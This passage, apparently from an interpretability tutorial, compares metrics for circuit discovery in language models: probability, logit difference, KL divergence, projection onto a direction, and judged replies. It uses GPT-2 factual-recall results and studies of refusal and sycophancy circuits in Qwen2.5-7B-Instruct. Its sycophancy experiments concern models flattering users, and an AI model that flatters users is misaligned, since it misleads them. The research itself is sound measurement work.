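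Circuits with different components may also work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested each circuit on the conditions used to find the others and found that circuits with different edges could perform the same computation. The equivalent test here is to score every circuit with every metric, including judged replies, on prompts not used to select the components.

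## Measured differences between circuits found with different metrics

The worked example used invented numbers, so it can't show how much metrics differ in practice. Measuring that requires keeping the model, prompts and patches the same and changing only the metric. Researchers have done this mainly on tasks with a one-word answer.

### Probability and logit difference in factual recall

Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts like the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at each token position. Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves a fact at the last token of the subject's name, so Zhang and Nanda summed the effects at that token over all layers and divided the result by the same sum for the middle tokens of the name.

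| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add random noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With probability as the metric, recall seems to happen mostly at the last token. With logit difference, the middle tokens matter almost as much as the last token, and under noise they matter more. Switching the metric changes the ratio by a factor of about 3.5 in the first row and 2.3 in the second, while switching the corruption changes it by a factor of 2.5 for probability and 1.6 for logit difference. The metric therefore mattered somewhat more than the corruption in this experiment.

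The shape of the softmax function is a likely reason. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. A patch that raises its log-odds by 1 adds 1.7 percentage points, and a patch that raises them by 2 adds 5.9, which is 3.6 times the effect on probability for twice the effect on log-odds. As long as the answer remains unlikely, probability exaggerates the gap between the strongest position and the others.

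### Finding the heads that lower the right answer

In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on 500 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how many heads of two known kinds they detected. S-inhibition heads help the model avoid the repeated name, and negative heads lower the score of the correct name.

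| Corruption | Metric | S-inhibition heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name | Probability | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Another name | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Another name | KL divergence | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The probability metric missed one negative head because the right name's probability was already close to zero in the corrupted run. It averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, nearly three quarters of the maximum, but the detection threshold was a drop of 0.027.

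Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Patching with probability as the metric then missed both negative heads, while logit difference still detected them. A refusal metric based on raw probability would have the same problem in a compliant run, where the probability of refusal words may start near zero and a component that suppresses refusal can barely lower it further.

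When noise was added to the input, an early head also appeared to hurt the correct answer when measured by probability or KL divergence, although earlier work indicates that it helps. The effect was negative but smaller with logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms because such inputs did not appear in training.

The choice of corrupted prompt can matter more than the choice of metric. The main experiment changed only the repeated name and missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Changing the names at their first occurrence instead revealed all three heads with almost every combination of metric and corruption.

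### Raw logits, probabilities and differences

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how three chat and base models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions, measuring both logits and probabilities throughout. They argue that the two are complementary because logits are better for detecting components that push an answer down, while probabilities show how an answer ranks against the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparison between models with different logit scales.

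Probabilities also don't change when every token's logit shifts equally. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the last layer raised the logits of all tokens without changing their probabilities. If a researcher used the raw logit of "Sorry" as a refusal metric, a layer like this could appear to promote refusal.

The choice of metric also affects the comparison between attention and MLPs. Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the outputs of both at each layer of Olmo. At layer 29, both raised the logits of the answer letters considerably. But the MLPs raised all four about equally, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 favoured the chosen letter. Attention and MLPs would therefore appear similarly important under a raw logit metric, but almost only attention would appear important under a logit difference.

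These are direct contributions to the output. Patching whole layers switched the model's choice of letter at layer 24, two layers before the largest increases in the answer's logit began. The locations differ because patching also captures effects that pass through later layers.

### A task on which two metrics agree

*Weight Patching* compared an internal metric with an output metric on writing only in capital letters, a behaviour that extends over a whole reply. The researchers copied parts of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B into the base version and kept the prompt the same.

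The internal metric was the cosine similarity between the residual stream and a task vector, which is the average difference between activations with and without the instruction. The output metric was the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token distribution. Most of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were the same under both metrics.

This task is probably easier than refusal. The researchers chose six instruction tasks from a larger benchmark because steering with the task vector worked reliably on them. They also chose the layer for the metric by how well steering worked there. The comparison therefore covers a case in which the internal vector was already known to control the output.

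Capitalisation also affects nearly every word from the first one onwards. KL measures any change in the next-token distribution, and for capitalisation much of that change is likely to be the behaviour itself. For refusal, by contrast, KL also counts changes in how the refusal is worded. The capitalisation task vector is also close to the output vocabulary in at least one model, Llama-2-13B, where its nearest tokens include "capital", "letters" and "upper".

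The main version of the internal metric is computed from layer 20 of 32, so components after that layer cannot affect it. The agreement on late neurons therefore presumably depends on the paper's second version, which uses the last layer. Two metrics that both measure the model's final state are less likely to give different results.

In the same paper, rankings changed considerably when exact weight patching, which copies a component's weights, was replaced with a gradient estimate of the same effect. Across three model sizes, the two methods shared only 66% to 68% of their top 20 heads. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap fell from 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one. If a researcher compares two metrics using gradient estimates alone, some of the disagreement may come from the estimates.

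*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports that KL led to the same broad conclusions as logit or probability differences. Those conclusions concern how much circuits vary between samples of prompts, so KL may still have selected different edges. KL was also unusable for some models. In Pythia-160M, rounding set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which made the divergence infinite.

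### Refusal circuits tested on three metrics

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Oscar Miró López-Feliu and Maya Ozbayoglu used several metrics to search for refusal and sycophancy circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested many of the circuits on generated replies. They divided the model at the layer where they measured the behaviour direction. Reconstruction circuits contain earlier edges that produce the projection onto that direction, and transmission circuits contain later edges that carry a change in the projection to the output.

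For the refusal reconstruction circuit, the clean run was the model's ordinary response to a harmful prompt. The corrupted run used the same prompt with the refusal direction removed at every layer. The metric was the projection at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. A circuit of 699 of the 260,956 edges (0.27%) had a faithfulness of 98.8% and a necessity of 93.9%.

These figures show that the edges account for the projection, but not that they account for refusal. The researchers therefore tested the 3,000 highest-scoring edges from the same ranking on 64 new prompts, using refusal log-odds and a classifier's labels of generated replies.

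| Condition | Mean refusal log-odds | Judged refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | −12.64 | 6.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges keep clean values | – | 95.3% |
| The 3,000 edges removed | −9.73 | 20.3% |
| Random edges removed (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 | – |
| The 3,000 edges removed, projection restored at layer 15 | 4.10 | – |

The search selected edges by their effect on the projection, but these edges also preserved refusal in the replies, and removing them sharply reduced both the log-odds and the judged refusal. Restoring only the projection at layer 15, one number per prompt token, recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). This is good evidence that projection, log-odds and judged replies can identify the same part of a model.

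However, the corruption makes that agreement easier to obtain, because it removes the direction that the metric measures and the search then selects edges that restore it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore don't conclude that all refusal depends on one dimension.

The log-odds and the judge also differ in one row. Log-odds of −9.73 correspond to a probability of about 1 in 17,000 that the reply opens with a listed refusal token, yet the judge classed 13 of the 64 replies as refusals. Averaging may hide a few prompts with much higher log-odds, or the damaged model may have begun its refusals with tokens not on the list.

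### A small gap in faithfulness and a large gap in refusals

The study also compared two ways of building a circuit that runs from input to output. The two-stage method joined the 699-edge reconstruction circuit to a separate set of edges after layer 15. The direct method ranked edges across the whole model at once. The researchers evaluated both with the same corruption and the same refusal metric at the end of the prompt.

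| Edges in the circuit | Two-stage faithfulness | Direct faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

At 10,699 edges, the two circuits are 14.5 points apart. When the model wrote replies with only the two-stage circuit active, it refused 90.6% of the prompts, compared with 51.6% for the direct circuit, a gap of 39 points (95% confidence interval: 27 to 52). The unmodified model refused 98.4%, and the model with the direction removed refused 31.3%. The two-stage circuit preserved 88% of the difference between those two rates, and the direct circuit preserved 30%.

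Converting faithfulness back into log-odds largely resolves the apparent inconsistency between the two results. If the endpoints are the averages in the earlier table, 4.94 and −12.64, the two-stage circuit has mean log-odds of about 2.4 and the direct circuit about −0.1. These correspond to refusal probabilities of 92% and 47%, close to the judged rates of 90.6% and 51.6%.

So the log-odds and the judge roughly agree about these circuits, and the discrepancy comes from the faithfulness ratio. The ratio gives equal weight to every unit of the 17.6-unit gap in log-odds between the endpoints, but most of the change in the replies happens within a few units of zero. A circuit can recover more than 60% of the gap while the model still rarely refuses.

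This conversion works poorly near the corrupted endpoint. Log-odds of −12.64 imply almost no refusals, but the judge labelled 31.3% of responses as refusals in this experiment. It labelled 6.3% as refusals in the earlier one, although the direction was absent at every layer in both, so refusal rates from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

### Sycophancy with removal and with isolation

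For sycophancy, the researchers gave the model the same questions with instructions that either encouraged or discouraged flattery. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 0 to 100. In one experiment, the clean and corrupted runs differed only in these instructions, a more natural corruption than removing a direction.

Removing the 50 top-ranked edges lowered the average rating from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing 50 random edges lowered it to 72.0. The model scored about 23 with the discouraging instruction, so the top-ranked edges account for roughly 60% of the full difference and the random ones for 14%. But the top-ranked edges reconstructed only 8.7% of the difference in projection.

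The judge and projection results come from tests that differ in more than the metric, so they do not necessarily conflict. The judge rated replies after the researchers removed the edges, which tests whether the edges are necessary. The 8.7% measures how much of the projection the edges can reproduce, which tests whether they are sufficient. A few edges can be essential to a computation that also needs thousands of others. To isolate the effect of the metric, a researcher would have to rate replies with only the 50 edges active, or measure the projection after removing them.

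The researchers searched for circuits from the instruction to the output, using the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one as the metric. A circuit of 9,776 edges had a faithfulness of 16.9% and a necessity of 101.1%. With only this circuit active, the judge's rating was 27.4, compared with 82.0 for the full model. With 99,979 edges, faithfulness rose to 76.8% and the circuit-only rating to 75.1.

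The next table also applies the faithfulness formula to the judge's results. For the steering circuits, faithfulness is the share of a steering vector's effect that passes through the circuit, measured with the shared-prefix token comparison.

| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness on the token or stored-answer metric | Faithfulness on judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, steering | 8,000 | 87.1% | 93.4% |
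| Refusal, two-stage | 10,699 | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Refusal, direct | 10,699 | 71.1% | 30.2% |
| Refusal, direct with complete paths | 21,605 | 86.5% | 75% |
| Sycophancy, steering | 2,998 | 91.6% | 98% |
| Sycophancy, instructions | 9,776 | 16.9% | about 8% |
| Sycophancy, instructions | 99,979 | 76.8% | 91% |

The 75% comes from 16 prompts, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points. The 8% is approximate because it uses the corrupted run's rating from a different set of questions.

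Every circuit with at least 85% faithfulness on the first metric also preserved most of the behaviour in the replies. Below that level, the first metric is a less reliable guide to the replies. A refusal circuit scored 71% but preserved only 30% of the judged effect, while a sycophancy circuit scored 77% and preserved 91%. Reporting only the first score could therefore overestimate the refusal circuit and underestimate the sycophancy circuit.

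### How much of sycophancy the projection covers

A further experiment tested the projection as a metric without searching for a circuit. The researchers stored a sycophantic and a normal answer to each of 64 questions and calculated the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. This difference was 0.251 under the flattering instruction and −0.146 under the other instruction, a shift of 0.397.

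They then ran the model with the flattering instruction and replaced parts of its activations at layer 20 with those from the other run. Each replacement partly reversed the shift.

| Part replaced at layer 20 | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that projection | 48.5% |
| The complete activation | 80.8% |

All three rows use the same prompts, layer and outcome metric, so they can be compared directly. Most of the effect at this layer doesn't pass through the projection, so a search that used the projection as its metric would miss a component that affected sycophancy only through the rest of the activation. Replacing the whole activation still leaves about a fifth of the shift, probably because the researchers replaced activations only at the response tokens and later layers could still attend to the instruction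 in the prompt.

This 29.7% is not directly comparable with the 94.2% for refusal, so the two figures don't show that refusal is three times as one-dimensional. The refusal experiment reversed a change the researchers had made along the refusal direction, while the sycophancy experiment used two instructions, which can change the activation in any direction. A matched test of refusal would replace the activation's projection onto the refusal direction with the value from a similar prompt that the model answers.

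### What changed in each comparison

Several of the study's circuits differ greatly in size, but the metric may not be the cause. The table lists what changed in five comparisons.

| Circuits compared | Metric | Corruption | Layers searched | Complete paths required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal projection (699 edges) and sycophancy projection at layer 15 (16,451) | Different directions | Different | Same | Both |
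| Refusal projection (699) and refusal steering (8,000) | Different | Different | Different | Both |
| Two-stage and direct refusal circuits (10,699 each) | Same final metric | Same | Same overall | Not for the direct circuit |
| Sycophancy projection at layer 15 (3,000 and 16,451) | Same | Same | Same | Only for the larger one |
| Sycophancy instructions, projection (200,000) and stored answers (99,979) | Different | Same | Different | Both |

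None of these comparisons changes only the metric. The two-stage comparison mainly tests the search procedure. It keeps the metric nearly fixed, although the 699 edges in its first stage came from a search on the projection.

The fourth row shows that requiring connectivity can change a circuit's size about fivefold, even when the metric stays the same. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges recovered 103% of the sycophancy projection, but many of them fed directly into the point of measurement and didn't form complete paths from the input. When the researchers required complete paths, a circuit of 3,403 edges recovered only 82%, and its necessity was 60%, compared with 87% for the unconnected set. Reaching 101% took 16,451 edges.

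The last row comes closest to a test of the metric, because both searches used the same pair of instructions. But one search stopped at an intermediate layer and the other continued to the output, so the candidate edges differed. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that edge counts are not directly comparable when circuits have different boundaries or targets. They also note that EAP-IG returns one high-scoring circuit, which may not be the only one.

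Cheng and colleagues controlled these factors better in their refusal experiment, where they repeated a search with directional KL in place of the logit difference. The resulting circuits had similar faithfulness, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare their edges.

### Why faithfulness is partly circular

Researchers usually calculate faithfulness with the same metric that they used to find the circuit. Suppose for simplicity that the effects of components add up. Then

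F(C) = Σ IE(c) over the circuit / Σ IE(c) over all components.

Among all circuits with k components, the one with the k largest effects on a metric has the highest possible F on that metric. A circuit of the same size selected with a different metric can therefore only match it or score lower. If two metrics each give a higher F to the circuit selected with them, that result follows from the selection and is not evidence about which circuit better explains the behaviour.

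Testing on new prompts can reveal a circuit that fits only the prompts used in the search, but not one that responds to the wording of a refusal, because that circuit will do so on new prompts too.

The circularity is only partial, because real components interact and EAP-IG only estimates their effects. For example, the direct refusal circuit's faithfulness fell from 74.4% to 71.1% when it grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges, which couldn't happen if every new edge had a positive effect and the effects simply added up. High faithfulness is therefore evidence that the selected edges work together, but it can't validate the metric.

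### Measuring overlap between circuits

The simplest way to compare two metrics is to calculate the Jaccard index of their circuits. Because large circuits overlap by chance, the index should be compared with its value for random circuits of the same size. Two random circuits of 8,000 edges each from a graph of 194,117 would share about 330 edges and have an index of 0.02. Two random circuits that each contain half of a graph's edges would have an index of about 0.33.

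Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the metrics used to find them measure different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as the existence of two different circuits that both nearly match the full model's performance on a task. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two have little overlap. A search could return either circuit, and a small change in the prompts might change which one it returns.

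A researcher can account for variation between prompt samples by repeating the search with the same metric on different samples. Suppose that circuits found with the same metric have an average index of 0.60. If circuits from two different metrics have an index of 0.55, the choice of metric makes little difference beyond ordinary variation. If the index is 0.20, the metric probably matters. Without the repeated searches, 0.55 could look like substantial disagreement.

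### Comparing whole rankings

Overlap depends on where the researcher cuts off the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by using the ranks of all n components:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and there are no ties. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The weakness of ρ is that it gives unimportant components as much weight as important ones. Suppose two metrics rank the 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B identically, except that one reverses the order of the top ten. Then Σ d² is 330 and ρ is above 0.99999. But if a researcher keeps only the top five heads from each ranking, the two circuits have no heads in common.

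The correlation can also fall when the circuit is unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that rounding errors in single-precision KL affect many small edge scores but have little effect on the ranking of the largest edges. Such errors can lower the correlation across thousands of negligible edges. It is therefore better to report ρ for the components near the top of either ranking, along with the overlap at several cut-offs.

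Two metrics can also rank a component differently because of sign. Plain KL is never negative, so a component that strongly suppresses refusal has a high KL score but a large negative score on refusal log-odds. The component is important by both metrics but falls at opposite ends of their rankings. Ranking by absolute value removes this difference but also hides whether the component promotes or suppresses refusal.

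### Testing each circuit on the other metrics

Scoring every circuit on every metric, as in the worked example, addresses the circularity. In the resulting grid, the diagonal contains the circular scores, where a circuit is tested on the metric used to find it, and the other cells contain the informative ones. The result for the 3,000-edge refusal circuit, for example, is off-diagonal because the search used the projection and the test used judged replies.

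*IBCircuit* (2026) also compares search methods by scoring their circuits on more than one metric at the same number of edges. On the Mary-and-John task, its circuits had a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than those of the established methods ACDC and EAP as the number of edges fell. Success on both metrics is more convincing than success on one. The study found that adding components continued to reduce KL after the logit difference was already large, so a circuit that seems complete on one metric may be incomplete on another.

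The circuits in such a grid should be equal in size, because a larger circuit tends to score better on every metric. Random circuits of the same size show how much of an off-diagonal score comes from size alone. The clean and corrupted runs should also differ widely on each metric. If their refusal rates differ by only 5 points, one changed label among 64 replies shifts faithfulness by about 31 points.

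The pattern of the grid can separate explanations that measures of overlap and correlation can't. Suppose the circuits found with log-odds and KL share few edges, but each recovers about 90% of the other metric's gap and of the judged refusals. They are then probably alternative circuits for the same behaviour. If instead the KL circuit recovers 90% of the KL gap but only 20% of the judged refusals, while the log-odds circuit recovers 85% of the refusals, the search with KL has selected components that change the output but contribute little to refusal.
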